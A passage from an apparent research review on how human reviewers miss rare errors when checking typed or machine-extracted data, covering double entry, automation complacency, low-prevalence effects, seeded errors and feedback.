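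### Typed records

Checking typed data against paper forms is the oldest form of document review. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to three methods of entering data from 30 sheets. One group typed the data once. Another used visual checking, which meant typing the data once and then comparing the entries with the sheets by eye. The third used double entry, in which someone types everything twice, a computer compares the versions, and a person looks only at the disagreements.

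Visual checking left about thirty times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing the data once with no check. Because of the remaining errors, two thirds of the students who checked by eye got the wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently the items in a questionnaire measure the same thing. Some values were off by more than 0.40.

The thirtyfold ratio may make visual checking look worse than it is, because the ratio also depends on how few errors double entry leaves. If a group makes 60 errors, and visual checking leaves 30 while double entry leaves one, the ratio is thirty to one even though visual checking caught half the errors. The comparison with unchecked data is stronger evidence against visual checking, but a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that checking had no effect.

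Other experiments from Barchard's laboratory produced very different ratios. In *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking* (2011), a conference poster about 38 students, visual checking left 25 times as many errors as double entry. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), a poster about 101 students, it left at least twice as many. The results for reading the data aloud to a partner also conflict. In the first experiment, this method left a tenth as many errors as visual checking, but in the second it left the most errors of the four methods tested. The first experiment had only about a dozen students per method, so a few careless or careful people could have changed the ranking.

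The largest of these experiments is probably the best guide. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in the data from 20 sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method. The students who used it still made mistakes, always by making the two versions match each other but not the sheet. Some introduced new errors this way.

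Double entry takes longer, which is why many researchers avoid it. The poster *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* found it slower than the alternatives. The poster lists three earlier studies with the same result, including Barchard and Verenikina (2013), and a fourth that found double entry the fastest.

Office staff did better than the students in *Preventing human error*, but they still missed many errors. *A comparison of error detection rates* (Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues, 2003) used 560 forms from the Japanese kidney transplant register. Two operators typed the data, and 358 of the 104,720 fields (0.34%) were wrong. The researchers compared double entry with reading aloud, in which one operator reads the typed data while another follows on the original form. For each method, they tested both the operator who had typed the data and a different one.

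| Method | Errors caught | Errors left | Fields still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry, different operator | 88.3% | 42 | 0.04% |
| Double entry, same operator | 69.0% | 111 | 0.11% |
| Reading aloud, different operator | 59.5% | 145 | 0.14% |
| Reading aloud, same operator | 39.9% | 215 | 0.21% |

The closest comparison is reading aloud by a different operator, because someone who reviews extracted data didn't produce the values either. This method missed 40.5% of the errors, which were about a third as common as in the output of software that gets 99% of fields right. Reading every value aloud should make fields harder to skip, but the listener can still hear a value without finding it on the form.

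Only two operators typed the data, so another pair might have produced quite different percentages. The true detection rates may also be lower, because if the researchers learned of the 358 errors only through the checks, the count leaves out any error that every check missed.

Although few fields contained errors, many forms did. Each form had 187 fields and an average of 0.64 errors, so if the errors were independent, about 47% of the forms contained at least one.

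### Whether rarity caused these misses

Barchard's and Kawado's teams compared methods of checking but did not vary the error rate. Their results show that people who compare typed data with a source can miss a large share of errors when errors are rare, but not that the rarity causes the misses. The same operators might have missed 40% of the errors even if a fifth of the fields had been wrong.

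In the experiment with transplant forms, something besides rarity affected how many errors people missed. Operators who read aloud missed 40.5% of other people's errors but 60.1% of their own, although the errors were the same and equally rare. A person who has misread a handwritten 7 as a 1 may well misread it again, and may also trust their own typing. Neither problem applies directly to a reviewer of extracted data, although the software and the reviewer could both misread the same faint digit.

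To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would have to give similar reviewers the same forms with, say, 1% of the fields wrong in one batch and 20% in another. The batches would have to share identical errors, so that the rarer errors were not also harder to see. To encounter 50 errors, reviewers would need to check 5,000 fields in the first batch but only 250 in the second. Fatigue could then explain a difference in misses unless the researchers compared reviewers over equal amounts of work.

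Klein, Goodhue and Davis (1997), in *Can Humans Detect Errors in Data?*, used signal detection theory to predict how base rates (prevalence), goals and incentives would affect the detection of errors in business data. In two laboratory experiments, incentives and an explicit goal of finding errors each changed how well people detected them. Klein and colleagues present this as a challenge to the earlier view that people are simply poor at noticing wrong data.

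Klein later returned to base rates in *Detecting Data Errors in Organizational Settings* (2000), which describes experiments where people's expectations about the error rate improved their detection of errors. *Detecting errors in data* (Klein, 2001) argues that such expectations matter when people develop them through direct experience. On this view, telling reviewers in a memo that the software is 99% accurate should affect them less than a few weeks of seeing almost nothing but correct fields. The small effect of written information on rare mismatches in Davis and colleagues' second experiment is consistent with this, but would also be expected if rarity had little effect.

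These experiments concern people who use data, often without the source document beside them. To find an error, they have to notice that a value is implausible, which depends on knowing the subject. Klein (2007), in *Detection and correction of data errors*, found that consulting actuaries, who calculate the cost of pensions, were effective at detecting errors in the data they used, and that incentives and the importance of an error affected how they looked for errors. A loan officer uses the same kind of knowledge to notice that an extracted salary of 480,000 a year is implausible for a junior clerk. This knowledge doesn't help when a salary of 48,300 is extracted as 43,800, because both are plausible and only the payslip shows which is right.

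## Studies of people checking reliable machines

In the typing experiments, people checked entries that other people had made. Reviewers of extracted data check the output of a machine, often one that has been right thousands of times, so they may miss errors because of automation complacency rather than because errors are rare.

The two explanations are hard to separate in document work because more reliable software also makes errors rarer. If a bank buys such software and its reviewers then miss a larger share of the errors, either explanation could account for it. The most useful experiments change a machine's track record without changing how many failures people see, or change what people believe about the machine.

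### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three tasks in a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a target centred with a joystick, pump fuel between tanks, and watch four gauges for pointers that drifted off centre. They did the first two tasks by hand, while software monitored the gauges.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the software caught one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told everyone that the software was not completely reliable and told them to catch whatever it missed.

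For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of these people, and 9 for the other half. For another group, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After the fourth block, people with changing reliability caught more than 80% of the software's failures, while those with constant reliability still caught few. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every later block.

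Rarity can't explain this gap, because both groups had an average of 4.5 failures to catch per block while the software was running. Each of those blocks had either two or seven. Time on task can't explain the gap either, because both groups worked for the same length of time. Among people whose software had constant reliability, those with two failures to catch per block did not do significantly worse than those with seven. But an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a moderate effect of rarity.

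For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. Failures were now common for everyone, and people who had worked with constant reliability improved, but they still caught fewer than the others. Parasuraman and his team suggest that people form a view of a device early and stop questioning it if the device keeps behaving the same way.

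*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people on the same kind of simulator. After about 20 minutes, people were again worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

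People therefore seem to neglect a reliable machine when they have something else to do. A loan officer who approves extracted fields between phone calls is in that position. A full-time reviewer may be in a similar one, because forty fields, unlike four gauges, cannot be taken in at a glance, and checking one field leaves less time for the others. A daily quota could also compete for the reviewer's attention, much as the joystick task did.

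If varying reliability keeps people alert, giving analysts a mix of document types might help them catch errors. OCBC's extraction pipeline was more accurate on payslips than on financial statements, so an analyst who checks both works with varying reliability, unlike one who checks only payslips. This extrapolates a long way from the simulator study, in which people monitored gauges rather than documents and the automation missed one malfunction in eight even at its more reliable setting.

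### Machines that almost never fail

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested automation with reliability closer to that of good extraction software. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. One measure was whether they noticed a single automation failure during three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. People also monitored less well as they gained experience with the system and when the displays demanded more thought.

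The decline with experience is evidence against the idea that reviewers will get better with practice, but its cause is unclear. After three sessions with a reliable system, people may be more bored, trust the system more, or have learned that failures are rare, and any of these could explain the decline.

People also trusted the system more and monitored it less well when it was more reliable. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, adds that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often were worse monitors overall. Trust is a plausible cause of the poorer monitoring, but a more reliable system also fails less often, so people checking it are looking for rarer targets.

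In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) measured how often people notice rare automation failures. Seventy-three people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation failed twice, once by missing something it should have reported and once by raising a false alarm. Only 34% of the people caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm.

These percentages are imprecise because each person had only one chance to catch each kind of failure. About 25 of the 73 people caught the miss, so the true rate could be from about 24% to 46%. The two failures may also have differed in difficulty for reasons unrelated to their type.

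Still, the gap fits what one would expect when people check documents. A false alarm gives the person something to inspect, just as an invented entry can be compared with the page beside it, but nothing prompts the person to look for something the machine missed or a row dropped from the extracted data.

Failures were about as frequent as errors would be for a reviewer checking the output of very accurate software. At 99% accuracy and ten seconds per field, the reviewer would see two or three errors in 40 minutes. The reviewer has an advantage because the page stays on the screen, whereas a person watching a live feed has to look at the right moment.

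Sibley and colleagues also recorded how much people trusted the automation. Trust rose among those who did not notice the failures and fell among those who did. This makes it harder to interpret any study that links high trust to poor checking, including Bailey's. Trusting the machine may make people check badly, but people who check badly may also trust the machine because they never see it fail. A questionnaire given at the end of the session can't distinguish between these explanations.

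The eye-tracking data have a similar problem. People who caught the false alarm looked around the displays in a more complex pattern during the two minutes centred on it. A more active search could have helped them notice the failure, but noticing it could also have led them to look around more, because half of those two minutes came after the failure began.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a questionnaire about attitudes to automation, cites an experiment that compared people who supervised a machine with people who did the same job themselves. The supervisors detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than the people who worked manually. Some of this difference could be due to rarity rather than complacency. In the flight simulator described above, for example, someone watching the gauges without software would have 16 malfunctions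 to detect per block, while someone supervising the less reliable software would have only seven.

### Fatigue and trust during the work

Comparing each person with themselves avoids some of these problems. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour periods. The students had to find pairs of aircraft that would pass too close together. Half had software that highlighted pairs flying towards each other at the same height and left the decision to the student. The other half had software that automatically moved one of the aircraft.

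Thirty pairs were on course for a conflict, and the software failed to deal with the same six in both conditions. The simulation paused every three minutes for the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers checked whether the last two ratings before each failure predicted how the student responded to it.

Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they were more tired or felt more overloaded than usual. Students who were more tired than others also did worse. Everyone met the same six failures, so differences in how rare the failures were can't explain this.

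Contrary to the usual account of complacency, students resolved more of the missed conflicts when they trusted the software more than they usually did. Griffiths and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment that rising trust made people slower to step in, and they acknowledge that the predictors are inconsistent between studies. Trust might rise when a student feels on top of the work, which is also when the student is likely to notice a problem.

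The students' software worked for only 80% of the conflicts, so they regularly saw that it could fail. Trust might do more harm when a machine fails once in a hundred times, because people see few failures that could correct their impression of it. Fatigue would presumably matter at any level of reliability.

Students dealt with the software's failures more quickly when it only highlighted pairs of aircraft than when it moved the aircraft. Extraction software is more like the version that moved the aircraft, because it delivers a finished value. The equivalent of highlighting would be a program that only marked the gross pay line on a payslip and left the reviewer to read the number.

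Highlighting can also cause problems. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025), a study of simulated air traffic control, concludes that combining highlighting with a more automated aid could be beneficial if the highlighting still works when the other aid fails, but detrimental if both fail together. Software that fills in every field and colours the doubtful ones yellow combines the same two kinds of help. If the software assigns high confidence to a wrong value, it leaves the field uncoloured, and the reviewer may be less likely to check that field than if the software used no colours.

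### Machine advice about rare targets

In the cockpit and air traffic experiments, the person looks for the machine's failures, whereas in cancer screening the person looks for cancer, using the machine's output as an aid. Researchers studying screening can therefore vary the rarity of the targets and the reliability of the machine independently.

In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) showed 152 people without medical training 300 mammograms each, 30 of which contained a cancer. A message next to the image gave a computer's assessment, which was right about two thirds of the time for both cancers and healthy breasts.

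| | Computer reported a cancer | Computer did not report a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a cancer | 20 | 10 |
| Images without a cancer | 90 | 180 |

The experiment had four versions, with different people in each. The message was either definite ("Cancer Present") or tentative ("Cancer Likely"). In two versions, it appeared only when the computer suspected cancer. In the other two, the remaining images also had a message, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

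Overall, people missed more cancers when the computer had not reported them. Slips of the finger are an unlikely cause because people had to confirm each answer, and time on task is unlikely because the images came in random order. The computer's opinion mainly changed people's criterion, so that they needed more evidence to report a cancer when the computer had not reported one. Their sensitivity did not differ reliably overall.

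Patterson and Kunar call this over-reliance, but some of it could be a sensible response to prevalence. In the table, 18% of the images the computer reported had a cancer, compared with 5% of the rest. Under the signal detection formulas, if misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 would miss 54% of cancers without a computer. With the computer's results, the same observer would miss 67% of the cancers the computer had not reported and 40% of those it had. Total misses would fall to 49%, even though the observer would do worse whenever the computer failed.

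If the fields that software marks as safe really are safer, a reviewer who misses more errors in them is not necessarily being careless.

The numbers in the table were the same in all four versions, so prevalence can't explain the effect of the messages. The computer's classification affected misses more when every image had a message. It also affected them more when the message read "Present" instead of "Likely". People missed the fewest cancers overall in the version that showed "Cancer Present" on images the computer flagged and no message on the others. An explicit all-clear seems to discourage searching more than no message does, though both give the same information.

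These comparisons are less secure because, in the version with "Cancer Likely" on some images, people missed more cancers when the computer had reported them than when it had not. Patterson and Kunar can't explain this odd result, which contributes to the effects of both the wording and having a message on every image. The experiment also had no group working without a computer, so we can't tell whether people missed more cancers when the computer gave no message or a negative one than they would have missed alone.

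If the finding holds, it matters for data extraction because a filled-in field is close to an explicit message that the value is correct. The software presents the value in every field as the answer, even though it doesn't print "correct" beside a number such as 4,380. When it marks some values as doubtful, it still presents the others as answers.

People's beliefs about a machine can also change how they search. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier work by Kunar and Watson in which describing a computer aid as more fallible reduced over-reliance on it. This is some of the clearest evidence that trust has an effect of its own. It also gives a bank reason to be careful about telling its reviewers that the software is 99% accurate.

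### A recogniser that made no mistakes

People do not always defer to a very accurate machine. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked people in London to judge 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatched. The researchers told participants that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the face recognition software had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. Participants judged each pair first without help and then again after seeing the software's output. One group of 54 saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

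The software got all 160 pairs right, so the experiment shows how people use correct advice, not whether they catch a machine's errors. Anyone who copied the software every time would have had a perfect score, but nobody did. People improved with its help, by a similar amount in both groups, but they often overruled it.

The faces were hard to match, and in a pilot people judged the average pair correctly only 64% of the time. When two photos look like different people, it takes a lot of trust to accept a machine's answer that they show the same person. A reviewer has less reason to reject the software's reading of a clearly printed number, but might well reject its reading of a smudged one. A bank that encourages its reviewers to distrust the software therefore risks more wrong changes to correct values.

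The form of the advice affected people's criterion for saying "match". Those who saw only a verdict said it more readily than those who saw a score, so they missed more mismatches. The difference appeared even in the answers they gave before seeing the software's output for that pair. It emerged within the first 40 pairs, so fatigue is unlikely to be the cause.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that people came to expect matches after a long run of "match" verdicts, whereas a score let them see that some matches were borderline. A verdict after every answer also closely resembles trial-level feedback, which makes people require more evidence before reporting a rare target in visual search.

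However, the verdicts may not have made people any more biased than rarity alone would have. In a further experiment, 111 people judged the same pairs without hearing anything about the software, and their criterion did not differ reliably from that of the people who saw verdicts. The people who saw scores were less inclined to say "match" than those who heard nothing about the software, so showing scores may reduce the effect of rarity.

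The scores also helped people decide how far to trust each piece of advice. They changed their confidence much more when the score was far from the threshold than when it was close. People who saw verdicts changed their confidence by about the same amount however far the underlying score was from the threshold. For extracted fields, this would favour showing a confidence score with each value, provided that values with low scores are more likely to be wrong.

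Attitudes to artificial intelligence did not help predict who followed the advice. In the group that saw verdicts, answers to ten questions about trust were almost unrelated to how much people gained from the software (a correlation of −0.04). People who were better at the task on their own achieved a larger share of their possible improvement. With 56 people, a weak link between trust and reliance could have gone unnoticed, but a bank that surveyed its staff about trust would probably learn little about how they check.

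### When the face recogniser is wrong

Other face-matching experiments did include machine errors. According to Mueller and colleagues, Fysh and Bindemann found that people judged pairs less accurately when the software was wrong and more accurately when it was right. The researchers made up the software's answers in that experiment; no real software was used.

Carragher and Hancock based their software on a real system. In five experiments, they told people the software's exact accuracy, which was more than 90%. Most people did better with the software than without it, but the average person using it did far worse than the software alone. People failed to spot its errors and overturned many of its correct answers.

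Half of the face pairs in those experiments were mismatches, so people can't have missed the software's errors because mismatches were rare. The software's errors were fairly rare, though. Trust in the software might explain why people accepted its wrong answers, but not why they rejected so many of its right ones. Difficulty in telling faces apart would explain both.

Carragher and Hancock found that people and the software tended to struggle with the same pairs, so made-up errors on random pairs could be easier to catch in a test than a real system's errors. They tested this by having the software fail on pairs that people found either easy or hard. To their surprise, the difficulty of those pairs made no difference to how well people did with the software's help. The same question arises with documents, where a faint 7 that the software reads as a 1 may also look like a 1 to the reviewer.

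### Trust and rarity in extracted data

The experiments differ in which causes of missed failures they can exclude. The table applies this to the main result of each one.

| Study | Rarity | Trust in the machine | Time on task | No source to compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1992 | Excluded, since both groups met equally many failures on average | Likely | Excluded, since both groups worked equally long | Excluded, but each failure lasted only ten seconds |
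| Bailey and Scerbo | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely, since people could watch the displays |
| Sibley and colleagues | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely, since people could watch the feeds |
| Griffiths and colleagues | Excluded, since everyone met the same failures | Unlikely, since higher trust went with fewer misses | Likely, in the form of fatigue | Excluded, since the aircraft were on the map |
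| Patterson and Kunar | Explains some reliance, but not the effect of the message | Likely | Unlikely, since the order was random | Excluded, but the cancers were hard to see |
| Mueller and colleagues | Likely, for missed mismatches | Can't explain misses, since the machine was always right | Unlikely, since the bias appeared early | Excluded, but the faces were hard to compare |

People in all of these experiments had some way to check the machine, so the lack of a source can't be the main reason for the misses. However, the evidence was sometimes brief or hard to read. A reviewer with a clear scan can read the source easily and for as long as needed but, like the people in the simulators, is tempted not to look.

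An experiment with documents could separate the effect of trust in the source from the effect of errors being rare. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same forms, with the same 1% of fields wrong, and tell one group that software had filled them in and the other that a trainee had. Any difference in how many errors the groups missed would come from their beliefs about the source. Raising the error rate for half of each group would show the effect of rarity.

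The errors would need to be chosen with as much care. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) provides a useful example, although its checker was a language model. The researchers planted several kinds of error in a table of data from published studies. They changed dates, gave every study the same type of objective, inserted unrelated passages of text, and swapped whole columns and rows. The model caught only one of ten wrong publication dates. The swaps are a good test of people too, because every swapped value appears in the documents.

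Even this design would separate the explanations only for a while. Reviewers who believe that a trainee filled in the forms will find 99 out of 100 fields correct, and after a few hundred fields they may trust the trainee as much as the software. Trust based on a good record is nearly the same belief as the expectation that errors are rare, and reviewers can learn both from the same run of correct fields. A separate effect of trust would be easiest to see early, before the reviewers' own experience outweighs what the researchers told them.

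## Trials of seeded errors, feedback and incentives

If reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare, an organisation can plant some so that reviewers come across errors more often. It can also tell reviewers how well they are doing, or reward them for what they find. With any of these remedies, reviewers still compare the same fields with the same page.

### Bursts of common targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested several remedies on searches for weapons in luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the most effective one. After practice, people searched 1,000 X-ray images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers interrupted this work with ten bursts of 40 images. Half the images in each burst contained a target, and people learned after each image whether they had been right.

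With the bursts, people did not miss a larger share of targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. They also made more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. The bursts therefore seem to have kept people's criterion low without making them better at recognising weapons. In later studies of cytologists and new airport officers, a burst had a similar effect on the criterion during the low-prevalence work that followed, and also raised sensitivity.

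Caruso and colleagues suggest that people used the bursts to estimate how common targets were, because they got no feedback at any other time. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials, or several minutes for a reviewer who spends ten seconds on each field. Wolfe and colleagues inserted one burst for every 100 ordinary images, so they showed people 200 extra targets to help them find 20.

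### Probes spread through the work

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra targets also help when they are scattered through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Each student did this once without extra displays and once with 50 extra displays. Some students saw the extra displays in a single burst, and half of those displays contained a T. The other students saw them as "probes", which appeared one at a time throughout the session and always contained a T. After each extra display, students learned whether it had contained a T, and a red circle marked any T.

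Both methods helped students find more of the ordinary Ts, by about the same amount. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. Students also searched longer before answering "absent", 2.99 seconds on average instead of 2.76.

The second experiment tested whether probes help people find targets that differ from the ones in the probes. 160 students looked for either a T or an O among Ls and Qs, and each target appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. Students whose probes all contained the same letter found more of that letter in the ordinary displays, but no more of the other one. Students improved slightly at finding a letter that appeared in 20% of the probes, and improved most at finding one that appeared in all of them.

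Becker and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 32 students, using an eye tracker and larger displays of 24 letters. One target appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. Overall, detection rose from 68.0% without probes to 75.6% with them.

With probes, the share of targets that students never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for about 70% of the drop in misses. Yet students did not search more of the display. Before correctly answering "absent", they looked at about 16.5 of the 24 letters without probes and 16.8 with them, a difference that was not reliable. Instead, the probes changed which letters they looked at first. If most probes contained an O, for example, students started with the round letters.

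In a fourth experiment, with 81 students, only half got feedback on the probes. Detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4% overall, and the benefit of probes did not differ reliably between the two groups. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because people who don't get it miss about 30% of the probes, and missed probes can't make targets seem more common.

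These gains are modest given the large number of probes. In the eye-tracking experiment, one display in four was a probe and the share of displays with a target doubled from 20% to 40%, but students still missed about a quarter of the ordinary targets. None of the experiments used targets as rare as the errors made by software that extracts 99% of fields correctly.

### What to plant in a document

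The result for unprobed targets suggests that seeded errors must resemble the errors the software makes. Swapped digits are the easiest errors to plant, because a program can change 4,830 to 4,380 whatever the number represents. But a reviewer who keeps finding swapped digits may learn to compare digits and give no more attention than before to labels, column headings or missing rows. If so, the seeded errors would not help the reviewer catch net pay entered as gross pay.

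It is uncertain how close the resemblance must be. Becker and colleagues' experiment was a severe test because they chose letters with no features in common, one straight and the other round. In the burst experiment, people benefited even though the guns and knives in the bursts were different from those in the ordinary images. Wolfe and colleagues also found that people detected a rare tool more often if another tool was common, but a common water bottle did not help them find a rare gun.

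When people check documents, planted errors may only need to resemble real ones in the kind of check that reveals them. A checker who compares the number with the page can catch both swapped and misread digits, but not a value taken from the wrong place. An organisation might therefore need to plant errors for each kind of check, rather than for every possible mistake. This idea is extrapolated from studies that used letters and weapons, and none of them tested it on documents.

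Where the seeded errors are placed could matter as much as what they look like. Suppose a reviewer has time to compare 28 of the 40 fields in a file. If seeded errors work on documents as probes did in the eye-tracking experiment, the reviewer will still compare about 28 fields, but will favour the kinds of field where seeded errors have turned up. This helps if the software makes its errors in those fields too. If all the seeded errors are in amounts and the software mostly gets dates wrong, seeding could make the reviewer worse at catching the software's errors.

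Realistic errors to seed can be taken from reviewers' past corrections, but these include only errors that someone caught. If reviewers usually overlook dropped rows, few of the seeded errors will be dropped rows, even though reviewers need the most help catching those.

Planting errors in documents takes less time than adding displays to an experiment, because a program can alter fields that the reviewer has to check anyway. In 10,000 fields with 100 real errors, planting 900 more would raise prevalence from 1% to 10%. Checking all the fields at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours, and correcting the planted errors at ten seconds each would add two and a half hours.

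Seeding errors puts the data at risk, though. A reviewer who missed a quarter of the seeded errors would leave 225 of them in the records, more than twice as many errors as the software made. The program therefore has to keep the original values and restore them before anyone uses the data. It also has to send those 225 fields back for checking, because the reviewer never saw the values the software extracted.

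### Planted weapons at airports

For years, airports have used threat image projection to insert pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A screener who reports one learns at once that it was a test. Many countries require the system. Under European Union rules, screeners who find too few of the projected threats must get more training and pass a test before they return to work.

There is little public evidence on whether the system helps screeners find real threats, and the performance data from the United States are secret. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not, but the two groups may also have differed in training or equipment. Screeners said the system made the job more engaging, so it might work by keeping them alert as well as by making threats seem more common.

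Projected threats do not always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate a sample of 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. By their ratings, 34% had at least one of these problems.

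The problems were much more common when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start looking for signs of a fake instead of for weapons. Screeners at this airport found 88% of the projected threats, but some may have been easy to find because they looked wrong.

Reviewers could learn to recognise seeded errors in typed fields, even though these errors have no outline or shadow to reveal them. If the software writes every date in the form 1980-04-03, a seeded date written as 3/4/1980 stands out before the reviewer has looked at the page. So does a monthly salary of 9,999,999. Reviewers who catch such errors are practising a quick scan of the column of values, when the bank wants them to compare each value with the page.

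### When planted targets cause false alarms

The experiments in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether planting targets is a better use of staff time than having two people read every image. A breast-screening service in Victoria, Australia, uses double reading, with a third reader settling disagreements. In the alternative, one person read each image and spent the time saved on "catch trials", extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. These raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Under both procedures, a target counted as found only if a second person agreed.

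In the first experiment, people looked for a faint T on a noisy background. They probably found more targets with catch trials but probably also made more false alarms, and the evidence that their sensitivity improved was weak. In the second, they had to tell blurred discs, which stood for malignant tumours, from sharp-edged ones. Catch trials again seemed to increase detection, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with double reading. The researchers advised against a clinical trial.

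Only seven pairs of people did the double reading in each experiment, so a modest difference in sensitivity could have gone unnoticed. Catch trials were also compared with a demanding alternative, a second reader, and showed no clear advantage over it. A bank with one reviewer per file would be adding catch trials to a single check, and the experiments can't show whether that helps because they did not include a single check without catch trials.

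The number of extra false alarms probably depends on how easily people can recognise a target once they look at it. Becker and colleagues' students could hardly mistake an L for a T, so they could report targets more readily without making many more mistakes. The blurred discs resembled the background, and the same readiness led to many false alarms.

When a reviewer wrongly suspects an error in a clearly printed income, another look at the page settles the question. Another look may not settle it for a faint handwritten digit, and the reviewer may then change a correct value. Seeded errors should therefore be safer in printed fields than in handwritten ones.

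Because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists, the researchers told participants in these experiments that the extra targets in the catch trials were fake and were there to raise prevalence. The catch trials still appeared to change participants' criterion, so the method doesn't seem to depend on secrecy.

### Choosing which items give feedback

Feedback on ordinary work tends to strengthen the low-prevalence effect, because most of the mistakes people hear about are false alarms. An organisation that plants its own test items can avoid this by choosing how many contain a target.

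*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. (Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.) The users had to identify blast cells, a sign of cancer, in pictures of white blood cells. They got no feedback on two thirds of the pictures, and 20% of those showed a blast cell. They got feedback after every answer on the other third, of which 20% showed a blast cell for some users and 50% for others.

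Users who got feedback on the balanced set missed fewer blast cells in the pictures without feedback but made more false alarms, so their errors were split much more evenly between misses and false alarms. Among users whose feedback matched the true prevalence, individuals missed about 35 to 40% of blast cells and made false alarms on about 10 to 15% of pictures without blast cells.

The groups differed in more than feedback. Balanced feedback raised the share of blast cells across all the pictures a user saw from 20% to 30%. It also changed the best strategy for winning the contest, because scores depended only on the pictures with feedback. A user unsure about a picture had good reason to answer "no" when 20% of those pictures showed a blast cell, but not when half of them did. An organisation that wants fewer misses may not care which of these changes produced the effect, but one that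 doesn't score its reviewers on the test items should expect a smaller benefit.

Half of the users gave yes-or-no answers, while the rest used a slider to estimate the probability that a picture showed a blast cell. Probabilities are useful because a program can correct them if people consistently guess too low or too high. Epping and colleagues used the formula

ln[*f* / (1 − *f*)] = α ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + β,

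where *p* is the original estimate and *f* the corrected one. They chose α and β to fit the pictures with known answers. A positive β raises every estimate, and an α above 1 moves estimates further from 50%.

They applied this correction first to each person's estimates and then to the average of nine people's estimates. The table shows results for users whose feedback set contained 20% blast cells, with any probability above 50% counted as a "yes".

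| Answers | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | About 35–40% | About 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | About 60% | About 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | Below 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually | About 55% | Below 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and as a group | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting individuals' estimates alone made misses more common. This can happen because, when only one picture in five shows a blast cell, a person with weak evidence should seldom give a probability above 50%, and averaging such cautious estimates understates what the group knows. If two people judge independently and each arrives at 40%, the combined probability is 64%, because each has found evidence that raises the starting figure of 20%. The second correction makes up for this. Before it, about three quarters of the pictures with an average estimate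 between 29% and 43% showed a blast cell.

Few banks would pay nine people to check the same field. The method could still help with doubtful fields that two or three people have already seen, if the bank has enough fields with known answers to fit the formula. It can't catch an error in a field that no reviewer compared with the page, because the reviewers' answers would contain no evidence of the error.

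Epping and colleagues also show that a majority vote can make the low-prevalence effect worse. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students classified blood cells without feedback. When 10% of the cells were blast cells, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person is right about a target with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

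*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

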